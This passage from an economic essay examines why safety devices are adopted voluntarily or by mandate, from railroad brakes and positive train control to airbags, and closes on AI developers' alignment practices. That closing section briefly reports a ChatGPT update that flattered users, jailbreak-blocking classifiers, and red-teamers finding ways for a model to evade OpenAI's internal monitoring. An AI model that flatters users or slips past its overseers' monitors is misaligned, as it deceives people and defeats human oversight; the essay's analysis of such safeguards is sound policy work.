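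At the average death rate of those years, a railroad with 10,000 employees lost about 22 of them a year. Their deaths would have cost the railroad $4,400 a year before the law and $44,000 after. The larger sum was no more than about 1 percent of its wage bill, but the law also covered injuries, which were far more common.

The law raised L without telling railroads what to buy, so they could look for the cheapest way to prevent each kind of accident. Aldrich thinks this did more good than the many rules on locomotives and cars that Congress added after 1900. Most of those rules probably helped a little, but they dealt with minor risks, unlike the coupler and brake rules.

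The evidence that the liability law made railroads safer is mainly its timing, but other changes may also have helped. Fewer workers were new to their jobs, and from 1911 federal inspectors investigated serious accidents and published their findings. McChord explains that the ICC needed this power because railroad officials had been withholding facts that might hurt them in court. Liability thus gave companies a reason to hide the causes of accidents as well as to prevent them.

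### Economic deregulation and the fall in accidents

Railroad work became more dangerous again for about two decades after 1955, as the companies' profits fell. Federal rules limited what railroads could charge and made it hard to close lines that lost money. By the late 1970s, several of the largest freight railroads were losing money and at least three were bankrupt, according to *Rail Transportation* (1997), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 lifted federal limits on most freight rates and made it easier to drop unprofitable services.

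Major freight railroads had more than 11,000 accidents in 1978 and 1,867 in 2013, when they ran twice as many miles, so their accident rate fell by more than 90 percent. In *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety*, Ellig and McLaughlin credit the Staggers Act with about 89 percent of that decline. Both worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank at George Mason University.

One study used software to find the federal regulations that applied to railroads in each year from 1975 to 2013. It measured economic and safety restrictions separately by counting words such as "must" and "prohibited", then compared the counts with accident rates. Safety rules seemed to reduce accidents before 1980, when price controls left railroads too poor to maintain their track. After 1980 the number of safety restrictions kept growing, but most of the improvement in accident rates was associated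 with economic deregulation.

The mechanism is plausible because bad track derails the owner's own trains, so a railroad with money to spend has good reason to repair it. Railroads could also run more trains that carried a single cargo from one place to another, which reduced the dangerous work of sorting cars in yards.

The 89 percent figure deserves less confidence. The Staggers Act took effect everywhere at once, leaving no comparable American railroads without it, so a statistical estimate of its effect can easily include the effects of other changes from the same period. The word count also gives paperwork rules and track rules the same weight, and it doesn't measure enforcement. Congress had greatly expanded federal safety powers in 1970. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which uses those powers, told GAO that its inspections and fines had contributed to the large fall in accidents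 between 1978 and 1986. GAO could not link changes in how railroads operated to changes in safety because the data were too limited.

Even a smaller effect would matter for the argument about mandates, because a firm close to bankruptcy may neglect safety work that would pay for itself, and another safety rule does not give it the money to do that work. But deregulation mostly reduced accidents that damaged the railroads' own property, so the result provides little evidence about devices whose benefits go to other people.

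### Positive train control

Block signals only warn the engineer. McChord noted that some of the worst collisions happened on lines with these signals, because engineers missed or disobeyed them. In 1922 the ICC ordered railroads to install automatic train control on part of their lines, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Status Report* (2015). The equipment was expensive to maintain, and the ICC let railroads remove much of it as passenger traffic declined after the Second World War.

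Positive train control, the modern version, uses a computer on the locomotive that tracks the train's position and receives speed limits, switch positions and permission to enter each stretch of track by radio. The computer also calculates the train's stopping distance. If the train is about to break a limit, the computer warns the engineer, then applies the brakes if the engineer does nothing. The system can prevent collisions between trains, derailments from excessive speed, and accidents in which a train enters a work zone or runs through a wrongly set switch. It does not prevent mechanical failures or collisions with cars at road crossings.

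Railroads tested such systems from the 1980s but installed few. The FRA spent about $40 million on trials, and in 2005 it issued a performance rule meant to make voluntary adoption easier. Some companies pursued the systems where they saw a benefit. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, developed one for its Michigan line that let trains run at 95 mph. BNSF, a large freight railroad, won approval in 2006 to use another on 35 sections of its network. But the FRA had told Congress in 1994 and 2004 that the safety benefits alone could not justify requiring them everywhere.

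On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, in Los Angeles, and hit a freight train head-on. The crash killed 25 people and injured 102. The commuter train's engineer had been sending text messages. Congress had been working on a rail safety bill since 2007 and passed it less than three weeks after the crash. The law required positive train control by the end of 2015 on main lines with regular passenger trains, and on the largest railroads' busy freight lines that carried chemicals poisonous to inhale. Ellig complains that the hearings and committee reports never compared the requirement's costs and benefits or looked at alternatives.

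Interchange mattered again, because a locomotive had to work with the system on any railroad's track. Several voluntary efforts to agree on a standard had failed. The four biggest freight railroads had since chosen the same supplier's core technology, and as the bill advanced they worked to make their versions compatible, which the law then required.

#### The missed deadlines

The 2015 deadline was unrealistic because the system needed more than 20 major components, many still in development in 2013. By the end of 2012 railroads had spent $2.8 billion but had fully equipped less than 1 percent of the locomotives that needed it, according to GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013). GAO recommended letting the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) extend the deadline for individual lines. In October 2015 Congress moved it to the end of 2018 for all railroads, with up to two more years for those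 that met certain conditions. On December 29, 2020, the FRA (2020) announced that the system was working on all 57,536 miles where the law required it. That was more than 12 years after the law passed, compared with about seven for the couplers and brakes required by the 1893 act.

People died because of the delay. In May 2015 an Amtrak train entered a 50 mph curve in Philadelphia at more than 100 mph and derailed, killing eight passengers. Installing the system could also be dangerous, as mixed couplers had been during the earlier changeover. In February 2018 a railroad had switched off its signals near Cayce, South Carolina, for work that included preparing for positive train control. An Amtrak train ran through a switch still set for a siding and hit a parked freight train, killing two of the Amtrak crew.

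#### Costs and benefits

Roskind, an economist at the FRA, prepared the regulator's official estimate. It covers 20 years and discounts future amounts by 3 percent a year:

| Costs | $ million | Safety benefits | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 8,406 | Deaths avoided | 269 |
| Trackside equipment | 2,903 | Injuries avoided | 204 |
| Locomotive equipment | 1,614 | Property damage avoided | 159 |
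| Central offices and development | 283 | Other | 42 |
| Total | 13,206 | Total | 674 |

The rule's costs are about 20 times its benefits, and 14 times even under Roskind's lowest cost assumptions. The FRA said that the rule would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but Congress had required it. GAO found that some of the data were old and doubted that the figures were precise, but agreed that the costs probably exceeded the benefits.

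The actual cost was about what Roskind expected, or higher. Stout (2026), in *The Wrong Track*, estimates it at $10 billion to $15 billion over the installation period. Stout works for the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that is funded partly by companies and opposes new rail safety mandates. The government provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans toward the cost.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not write the rules, had been asking for systems like positive train control since 1970. In *Oversight of Positive Train Control Implementation in the United States*, its chairman told Congress that the system would have prevented 150 accidents the NTSB had investigated since 1969 (Sumwalt, 2018). By September 2018, the board had counted 22 such accidents since the law passed, with 29 deaths and more than 500 injuries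 (Sumwalt, 2018). The NTSB argued that trains need a backup because people make mistakes however good the rules and training are.

That is a good reason to want the system, but the NTSB's figures do not overturn the FRA's estimate. Associated Press' *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* gives the totals as 298 deaths, 6,763 injuries and nearly $385 million in property damage. Over 48 years, that is about 6 deaths, 141 injuries and $8 million in damage a year. If we value each death at $10 million and each injury at a generous $1 million, the annual harm is about $210 million, compared with Roskind's costs of about $880 million a year.

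The NTSB does not investigate every accident, so its count is too low. But all train accidents, excluding those at crossings or involving trespassers, killed about 10 people and injured almost 300 a year between 2003 and 2012. At the same values, preventing all these deaths and injuries would be worth about $400 million a year, still less than half the cost.

A much worse accident could change the result. Graniteville was a small town, and a similar chlorine leak in a city might kill many more people. To close the gap in Roskind's estimate, the system would have to prevent a disaster with roughly 1,700 deaths once every 20 years. No American train accident has killed close to that many people, though we can't infer much about very rare events from a short record.

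#### Whether the system could pay for itself

An earlier estimate by Resor, Smith and Patel was far more favourable. They estimated that installing positive train control across 99,000 miles would cost $2.3 billion to $4.4 billion and then bring benefits of $2.2 billion to $3.8 billion a year. If they were right, railroads had been passing up returns of 44 percent a year or more. Railroad managers could have made such a mistake, since they had misjudged the air brake a century earlier.

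Later evidence counts against it. Railroads spent several times as much per mile as Resor and colleagues had expected. The version they installed works on top of the existing signals, and GAO did not expect it to produce operating savings without further investment. One freight railroad told GAO that it already saved 4 to 6 percent of its fuel with separate software, and that linking this software to positive train control might save another 1 or 2 percent. At the fuel use and prices in Roskind's analysis, saving 2 percent of fuel across all the big freight railroads would be worth $175 million a year, about a fifth of the annual cost. The system also sometimes stops or slows trains unnecessarily, which the Federal Railroad Administration has found can seriously disrupt traffic.

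Stout argues that Congress fixed the requirements before the technology was ready and shut out better alternatives. The law specified the required functions so closely that the FRA could not accept cheaper ways of preventing the same accidents, although it did not name a product. The deadline further limited the railroads' options. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) describes a more advanced system that would also increase capacity and save fuel. No American railroad was installing it, partly because of the extra cost and partly because they were already struggling to meet the deadline.

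### Electronically controlled brakes

Ordinary freight trains still use Westinghouse's system, in which the signal to brake takes time to travel from car to car. This delay matters again because modern trains can be well over a hundred cars long. Electronically controlled brakes also use compressed air but send the signal along a wire, as the Burlington committee had wanted in 1887, so every car starts to brake at the same moment. This stops the train sooner and can reduce a pile-up after a derailment.

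Electronic brakes need a wire that runs through the whole train, so they are of little use on cars that mix with ordinary ones. They suit trains whose cars stay together, such as those that carry crude oil from one terminal to another. In 2013 a runaway oil train killed 47 people in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and several other oil trains derailed and burned in the United States. In May 2015 the Department of Transportation required electronic brakes on trains with 70 or more loaded tank cars of flammable liquid if they ran faster than 30 mph. The deadline was 2021 for the most dangerous liquids and 2023 for the rest.

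Railroads objected that the brakes were costly and unreliable, and that existing methods of braking from both ends of a train worked nearly as well. In December 2015 Congress ordered new tests and a new cost study, and told the department to drop the requirement if the costs exceeded the benefits. The new study found that the costs were higher, partly because railroads were carrying much less oil than the department had forecast. The department repealed the requirement in September 2018. Journalists then discovered that the study had left out up to $117 million in damage that the brakes might prevent. The department admitted the error but kept its decision.

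The dispute returned in February 2023, when a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, and burning chemicals forced residents to leave. The 2015 rule would not have covered this train even if it had stayed in force, because the train carried mixed freight and had too few cars of flammable liquid. The NTSB's chair pointed this out at the time, when many people were blaming the repeal. An overheated wheel bearing caused the derailment. Electronic brakes could not have fixed the bearing, but they might have made the pile-up smaller.

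Trackside detectors that measure the temperature of passing bearings were more relevant. No federal rule requires them, yet railroads had installed thousands, and accidents from axle and bearing failures had fallen by about 81 percent since the early 1980s. Stout reports that the largest railroads added roughly 1,000 within months of East Palestine and lowered the temperature that triggers an alarm. He takes this as evidence that liability, reputation and the cost of damaged equipment already give railroads enough reason to act. But the railroads made these changes after a disaster, while Congress was considering a bill to regulate detectors, so they may have been responding partly to the threat of a law.

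Stout also argues that the Railway Safety Act would have to prevent nearly 4,000 severe derailments in a decade to offset a $10 billion cost. That calculation counts only property damage, at $2.6 million per severe derailment. Norfolk Southern agreed to pay $600 million to settle residents' claims over the East Palestine derailment alone. Stout's evidence on small railroads is stronger. A study for Minnesota's legislature considered placing detectors every 10, 15 or 20 miles on nearly 1,000 miles of small railroads' track, and found that the costs exceeded the safety benefits at every spacing.

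A Senate committee approved the bill in May 2023, but the full Senate never voted on it. Senators from both parties introduced a new version in February 2026. Its main provisions cover detectors, inspections, tank cars and a minimum crew of two, but not electronic brakes.

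## What decided adoption across the cases

The table compares the main cases, and its middle columns follow the adoption condition. Whether a device paid for itself depends mostly on s and c. The need for others to adopt the device is n(x), and what buyers could see limits d. An accident's cost to the firm includes L and the firm's own wrecked property.

| Device | Who was harmed | Paid for itself? | Others had to adopt? | Buyers could see it? | Cost of an accident to the firm | What moved the industry | Years to near-universal use |
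|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air brake, passenger trains | Passengers, crews | Yes | Hardly | Partly | Wrecked trains | Private benefit | 8 |
| Air brake, freight trains | Brakemen | Not for one railroad alone | Yes | No | About $200 per worker's death | 1893 act | 23 |
| Automatic coupler, U.S. | Brakemen | Not for one railroad alone | Yes | No | About $200 per worker's death | 1893 act | 29 |
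| Automatic coupler, western Europe | Shunters | Doubtful | Yes | No | Unclear | Nothing yet | Not reached |
| Steamboat boiler safeguards | Passengers, crews | Probably | No | No | The boat, few lawsuits | 1852 act | 16 |
| Factory boiler inspection | Workers, owners | Probably | No | Only through inspectors | The factory | Insurers, then state laws | No good count |
| Block signals | Passengers, crews | On busy lines | No | Hardly | Wrecked trains | Private benefit | Not reached |
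| Seat belts | Occupants | Barely | No | Yes | Little | A New York law | 8 (new cars) |
| Airbags | Occupants | Not at first | No | After publicised crashes | Little | 1984 rule, then buyers | 20 (new cars) |
| Automatic braking | Occupants, other road users | Probably | No | Through ratings | Little | Pledge and ratings | 17 (new cars) |
| Table-saw brake | Users | No | No | Yes | An occasional verdict | Nothing yet | Not reached |
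| Positive train control | Passengers, crews, neighbours | No | Partly | No | Wrecked trains, claims | 2008 act | About 35 |

The figures in the last column depend on the starting date chosen. The coupler's 29 years run from Janney's patent in 1873 to 1902, but counting from 1887, when the railroads' association chose his design, gives 15. The freight brake's figure runs from 1887, when it first worked on long trains, to 1910, when 85 percent of the cars in a train had to have working brakes. The steamboat figure runs from the Franklin Institute's experiments to the 1852 act. Automatic braking first appeared in model year 2006, according to IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer*. The car figures cover only new cars, and spreading through all cars on the road takes about two decades longer.

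### Four explanations for delay

High cost keeps a safety device out of use only when the firm gets too little in return. Positive train control is the best example of a device that stayed rare because it cost too much. The regulator estimated that it cost about 20 times what it saved in accidents, and railroads installed little of it until Congress made them. Steel rails were also expensive, but railroads bought them without any law. Almost every device that stalled gave firms too little in return, but this only restates the adoption condition, so explaining each case requires identifying which return was missing.

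Some safety devices may have spread slowly because they mostly protected people other than the buyer. For example, American railroads barely had to compensate the brakemen crushed by couplers, so fitting a safer coupler would have saved a company at most about $1.80 a year per vehicle in payments. Factory owners neglected their boilers for a different reason, since they stood to lose the whole factory themselves. They could not tell a dangerous boiler from a safe one, and in one month of 1869 Hartford's inspectors found 226 defects in 332 boilers. The adoption condition uses expected values, but owners act on what they believe those values are. Railroad managers were just as unsure what a freight brake was worth, and so were car buyers offered an airbag in 1975.

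Carmakers fitted automatic braking for pedestrians to nearly all new vehicles before any rule took effect, even though it protects people who have no say in which car somebody buys. They did so because it added little to the cost of the version that protects occupants. Adoption seems to be slower for devices that prevent harm to outsiders mainly when protecting them takes a separate purchase.

Of the four factors, the need for coordination has the best evidence, which comes from the air brake. The same railroads soon put it on nearly all their passenger cars but left it off most of their freight cars, which travelled in trains with other companies' cars. Coordination may not explain the whole difference, because speed was also worth more on a passenger train and the freight fleet was far larger.

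Europe's hand-coupled wagons are the hardest case to explain as a failure of coordination, because Knorr-Bremse's cheaper coupler failed even though owners could have fitted it without waiting for anyone. American railroads are a milder example, since most of their cars still lacked automatic couplers six years after the industry chose a standard. The standard made couplers less risky to buy, but it didn't make railroads pay for brakemen's injuries.

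The best case for the role of weak liability is the 1908 law that made it easier for railroad workers to sue. It made deaths more expensive for railroads, and they responded as the adoption condition predicts, without a law requiring them to buy specific technology. The evidence that this saved lives is mostly based on timing.

The table saw is hard to fit to this explanation. The Osorio verdict did not make the large manufacturers change their saws, and the threat of lawsuits may have discouraged each of them from being the first to change. Higher damages would not have solved this as long as juries judged whether a safer saw was feasible by what competitors sold.

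Most of the long delays had more than one cause. Automatic couplers spread slowly on American railroads because the companies had to coordinate, the injuries fell on workers and did not appear in company accounts, and liability was weak. This combination may be why neither a technical standard nor a public campaign was enough to get the couplers adopted.

### Three jobs that mandates did

Some mandates mainly set a common standard. The 1893 act did this for couplers, including their height above the rails, and several northern railroads that had begun to convert stood to gain from it. Railroads had no reason to switch back afterwards, but maintenance remained a problem. In 1904, federal inspectors found faulty safety equipment on nearly a third of the cars they examined. A railroad had little reason to repair another company's car that it was hauling.

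Other mandates, most plainly the one for positive train control, forced firms to bear a cost that none would have borne alone. If a law solves a coordination problem, firms' own gains soon confirm that the device was worth having. But the market won't reveal a mistake when the law imposes a loss on firms for other people's benefit, so lawmakers have to estimate the costs and benefits correctly. Yet Congress passed the 2008 train control requirement without comparing them.

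The 1984 airbag rule made carmakers pay for the early experience that showed buyers what airbags were worth. After that, airbags spread mostly because buyers wanted them. A mandate of this kind may be needed for only a few years.

Mandates also sped up changes already under way. Without the 1893 act, on the earlier trend, the last American railroad cars would have received automatic couplers several years later. The electronic stability control mandate and the 1991 airbag law are more recent examples. Carmakers tend to introduce crash-avoidance features on a few luxury models, and a mandate shortens the wait before ordinary cars get them. HLDI (2015), the insurers' data institute, estimated that a mandate for all 2016 models would bring some features to 95 percent of registered vehicles up to six years sooner.

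Voluntary pressure can also speed adoption. Carmakers had pledged to fit automatic braking, and IIHS expected the share of registered vehicles with it to rise from about 5 percent in 2018 to 24 percent in 2023. Headlights that turn with the steering also reduce insurance claims, but carmakers had made no such pledge for them, and their share was growing by only one percentage point a year. The pledge probably explains some of the gap, though buyers may just want automatic braking more.

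### Aviation, where the industry asked for a law

In most of these cases, firms resisted the mandate or were divided over it, but American aviation companies spent the early 1920s asking Congress to regulate them.

After the First World War, discharged military pilots bought surplus planes for a few hundred dollars and toured the country selling rides and performing stunts. According to Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce figures reported in TIME, established companies operated about 600 planes in 1922 and had 12 accidents, while the touring "gypsy" pilots had 122 with roughly as many planes. The gypsy pilots' accident rate per plane was about ten times that of the companies, but the Chamber was a trade body that represented those companies, and its figures did not account for hours flown.

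Customers could not easily tell careful companies from careless ones. According to the Chamber, passengers assumed that every plane was airworthy and every pilot skilled. *Aviation, Herbert Hoover and His “American Plan”* (Johnson, 2001) describes a wider public that thought flying was extremely dangerous and had no real commercial use. Careful companies therefore lost business because of other operators' crashes.

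Suppose there are ten equal airlines, and each will have one crash unless it spends 30 on a safeguard. Each crash drives away customers worth 100, a loss split equally among the ten. An airline that buys the safeguard alone spends 30 to save itself 10. If all ten buy it, each spends 30 and saves 100, its share of the losses from ten crashes. Each airline is therefore better off not buying the safeguard, whatever the others do, but would gain 70 from a law requiring all ten to buy it. The tanker firms had no such reason to want a law, because the people hurt by their overturned trucks were not their customers.

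In July 1921, associations of aircraft makers, flyers, engineers and insurers met Herbert Hoover, the Secretary of Commerce, and then drafted a bill. Hoover called aviation "the only industry that favors having itself regulated by the Government". Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, considers this not quite accurate, since the aviation lobby often could not agree on what to do. Aviation was also not the only industry to favor regulation, since western steamboat owners had wanted better boiler inspection in 1852.

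Despite the industry's support, bills failed from 1921 to 1925, largely because members of Congress objected to federal control of flights within a single state. Congress passed the Air Commerce Act in May 1926. The first rules required licences for planes in interstate or foreign commerce, for their pilots and for the mechanics who repaired them, with a $500 fine for failing to apply, according to *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, the Federal Aviation Administration's profile of the first federal aviation regulator.

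Fear of flying was probably not the companies' only motive. The established ones already inspected their planes, so licensing would cost them less than it cost the gypsy pilots. The act also had the government set up light beacons and other navigation aids, which the companies wanted and did not have to pay for. A 1925 law had opened airmail contracts to private firms, and Downs thinks this drew in big investors and made some kind of federal regulation inevitable.

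Aviation companies have continued to treat safety as a shared concern. According to Higgins in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 and decided early on that airlines would share their data and not compete on safety. This is almost the opposite of a race to the top, such as when carmakers advertised their airbags to win customers from one another. An airline that calls its rivals dangerous may frighten passengers away from flying altogether.

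Will Hunt interviewed people in the aviation industry for a 2020 study of how it was adopting automation. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, reports that Hunt found little evidence that competition would override safety and saw signs of a gentle race to the top. Firms were using automation first for tasks such as planning routes and predicting maintenance, where errors do less harm than in flight control. When an Airbus advertisement implied that its planes were safer than Boeing's, airlines complained so strongly that Airbus withdrew it.

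Hunt's finding is weak evidence of what competition would do without regulation, because aviation already had strict rules and slow certification. People in the industry may also view it generously. About two weeks after Gupta's summary appeared, majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure finished an investigation of the Boeing 737 MAX, which had crashed twice in five months and killed 346 people. They concluded that pressure to compete with a new Airbus model had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule in ways that jeopardised safety. Boeing had also withheld a simulator result in which its own test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose a fault in the plane's control software, well over the four-second response time used in federal guidelines.

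The two accounts are compatible. A crash is very costly for a planemaker, so it has good reason to avoid risks that it recognises. But neither airlines nor passengers could see the flaw in the MAX before it crashed, and managers under pressure may persuade themselves that such a flaw is minor.

Shared fear has also not been enough to put every useful safety device in the cockpit. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. Many aircraft must already broadcast their position through ADS-B Out. A receiver, ADS-B In, shows pilots the traffic around them, but its value depends on other aircraft broadcasting. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in principle in November 2026 to require receivers on civil aircraft, while the rules for military aircraft remained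 in dispute. The final agreement, announced in December, covers both and sets a deadline at the end of 2031, according to *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (Daleo, 2026). Congress still has to pass it.

### Why the remembered cases mislead

People remember the air brake, the coupler and the airbag because they worked and because companies resisted them. A list of such devices will make industry look wrong and lawmakers look right, whether or not that is true of safety devices in general.

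Suppose companies reject 100 proposed safety devices, 30 of which are worth requiring. Lawmakers require 20 of those 30 and 10 of the other 70. Historians write about 18 of the 20 successes but only 2 of the 10 mistakes, because the mistakes are less interesting and nobody is proud of them. Industry was wrong in 90 percent of the cases in these histories, but about only 30 percent of all the devices it rejected.

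Many of the forgotten failures were in railroading. Inventors had patented more than 4,000 couplers by 1887, and most failed. If Congress had required the best available freight brake in 1886, railroads would have had to buy one that threw the rear cars of a long train into those ahead. The automatic train control that regulators ordered in 1922 is now obscure, because railroads later removed much of it. Some mistakes, such as the seat-belt interlock, remain famous, usually because they annoyed millions of voters.

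Successes that needed no law also get left out. Few people think of steel rails as a safety technology, and the pole that let British shunters couple wagons without stepping between them spread without a campaign. Omitting such cases makes mandates seem necessary more often than they are.

The remembered cases could also understate how often voluntary adoption fails, because a useful device that no company adopts and no regulator takes up leaves hardly any record. Nobody knows how many such devices there were. The table-saw brake might have been one of them if its inventor had not been a patent lawyer who started his own company.

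Comparisons within a single case are less affected by this problem. The difference between passenger and freight brakes is informative regardless of why the air brake was chosen as a case, and so is the fall in American coupling deaths compared with British ones. These comparisons help explain what held a device back, but they can't show what share of rejected devices the law should have required.

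To estimate that share, researchers would need a list of devices drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. They could take every safety device that engineers proposed in an industry during a given decade, including the failures. For each, they would record what it cost, how well it worked, who adopted it and whether a law required it. They would then compare similar firms or countries with and without the law.

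The National Transportation Safety Board's recommendations could be a starting point, since the board publishes them before anyone has acted on them and tracks what happens next. According to Daleo, 47 of the 50 recommendations the board made after the Potomac collision were still open in December 2026. But the board makes recommendations mostly after accidents, so this list would overrepresent devices that might have prevented a recent disaster.

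No study seems to have drawn a sample like this across industries. The closest is probably *Characterizations of Deployment Rates in Automotive Technology* (Zoepf and Heywood, 2012), which compares how fast many required and optional car features spread. Required safety and emissions features spread faster than optional ones, but Zoepf and Heywood found no clear causal link between an early requirement and rapid growth. Regulators may prefer to require features that are already spreading, because carmakers have little reason to oppose such a rule.

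How quickly a feature spreads is also a poor measure of its value. Antilock brakes and side airbags both take 31 years to reach 95 percent of vehicles on the road, according to insurers' estimates reported by Work Truck, yet Winston and colleagues found that antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries. A comparison of features that carmakers sold also leaves out devices that never reached a production car.

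## Which alignment techniques AI developers adopt without being made to

Frontier developers have adopted some alignment techniques that make a model easier to sell about as readily as railroads put air brakes on passenger trains. They have been slower to adopt techniques that delay a release or make a model refuse requests from paying customers, and have made more exceptions to them.

### Training on human feedback

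A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. This teaches it a lot, but it is still a poor assistant and may answer a question with more questions like it. Developers fix this by training it on human feedback. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. People then rank several of the model's answers to each request, and the developer trains a scoring model to predict their rankings. The scoring model can rate far more answers than people could, and the developer uses its scores to train the language model towards answers that people would rank highly.

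*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports how OpenAI used human feedback to train versions of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. People preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3. Training the largest version on feedback took less than 2 percent as much computing as the original training. The alignment tax included this extra computing and lower scores on several standard tests of reading and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the lost performance by mixing some of the original kind of training back in.

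OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train ChatGPT, which it launched in November 2022. Competitors soon trained their own chatbots in similar ways, though no law required it. Like the tanker firms' leak alarm, the technique cost little compared with the very large benefit to the companies that adopted it.

Customers also help to correct faults in alignment training. Training on people's ratings can teach a model to flatter, since people tend to rate flattery highly. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that praised users so lavishly that they complained, and the company withdrew it within days. But this only works when customers notice the fault and dislike it.

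Adopting a technique matters only if it works, and universal use of alignment training is poor evidence that it works against the worst dangers. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Today's methods may work well in ordinary use but fail in emergencies, as the freight brakes of 1886 did.

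### Filters, tests and monitoring

A misuse filter is a separate program that checks a customer's requests and the model's answers and blocks dangerous ones, such as instructions for making a biological weapon. It uses computing power and sometimes blocks harmless requests. Anthropic has run such filters on its most capable models since May 2025, and OpenAI introduced similar ones for biology that July.

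The cost of classifiers that block attempts to trick a model has fallen quickly. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) reported that Anthropic's early version cut the success rate of such attempts from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) described a version that added about 1 percent to computing costs and refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. It runs a check that uses little compute on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a filter that uses more.

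A filter can still be expensive if the developer has to delay a release until it is ready. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters were not yet good enough for them. With rivals only a few months behind, Anthropic probably loses more money from missed sales than it spends on computing for the filters.

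Every leading developer tests its models before release, but the time allowed for testing can shrink. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, giving testers about six months. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to test its newest models. The company attributed the shorter testing time to automated tests. Automation surely made the work faster, but a company that felt rushed would also have cut testing time, so the reason for the change is unclear. Anthropic has since brought outside evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture into the company with what Amodei calls "employee-like access".

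Internal monitoring is harder for outsiders to judge. Developers let their own models do much of their programming and research, and use other software to watch for signs of misbehaviour. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would expand its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they act. Two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, then spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI had been using in July and found several ways for a model to avoid it (METR, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. It now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship of that autumn.

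No customer could have noticed this gap, so d gave OpenAI no reason to close it. OpenAI had its own reasons to do so, since a model that escapes control can damage its developer's systems and reputation. But factory owners had as good a reason to maintain their boilers, and many still neglected them.

People outside the companies largely don't know what monitoring and safety research cost. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that developers disclose how they divide their computing power and let an auditor check the figures. Its example disclosure has 64 percent going to research that makes models more capable, 4 percent to other research and 4 percent to misuse filters. These numbers are only illustrative, but if real ones were similar, a developer could double the computing power it uses for filters and safety research by giving up an eighth of what it uses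 for capabilities research.

### Safety frameworks and their exceptions

A safety framework is a company's published plan for which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, Google DeepMind in May 2024 and Meta in February 2025. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025 that the 17-month gap between Anthropic and Meta was a reason not to rely on a race to the top. Adler accepted that competition can push developers to be safer, but saw no reason to think it would make every developer safe enough.

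Even Meta's late adoption may have had little to do with competition. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments persuaded 16 AI companies, including Meta, to promise to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta published its framework about a week before that summit. As automakers did with automatic braking, the companies made a public promise with a deadline, and some states have since made frameworks compulsory.

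Publishing a framework costs very little. Following it could be expensive, and several companies have left themselves a way out if a rival is less careful:

- OpenAI's version of April 2025 lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
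- Google DeepMind's 2025 versions make its adoption of the measures potentially dependent on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.
- Anthropic's version of October 2024 allowed weaker safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the framework to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

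The argument for these exceptions is that one company's caution achieves little if customers can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for misuse, since a filter on one chatbot protects hardly anyone if another will already explain how to build a weapon. It is much less convincing for loss of control, because each poorly aligned system can escape or cause damage independently, so a second one adds to the danger.

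Because of these exceptions, careful developers may keep their standards only as long as no major competitor abandons its own, so a single reckless company can release the rest from their promises. These developers resemble the tanker firms that would fit the hose connector if two-thirds of the others had it.

### Whether competition pushes standards up or down

The case for a race to the top comes mainly from Anthropic, which has made the idea part of its strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and competitors can copy safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

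In the adoption condition, easier hiring adds to the firm's own savings, s, and loyal customers add to d. Skilled researchers are scarce, so the hiring effect could be large. But Amodei offers no figures, and Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that recruits have an obvious reason to praise the values of the company they hope to join. Recruits can also reward only what they know about. They can read a published framework, but a gap in internal monitoring stays hidden until a group like METR looks for it.

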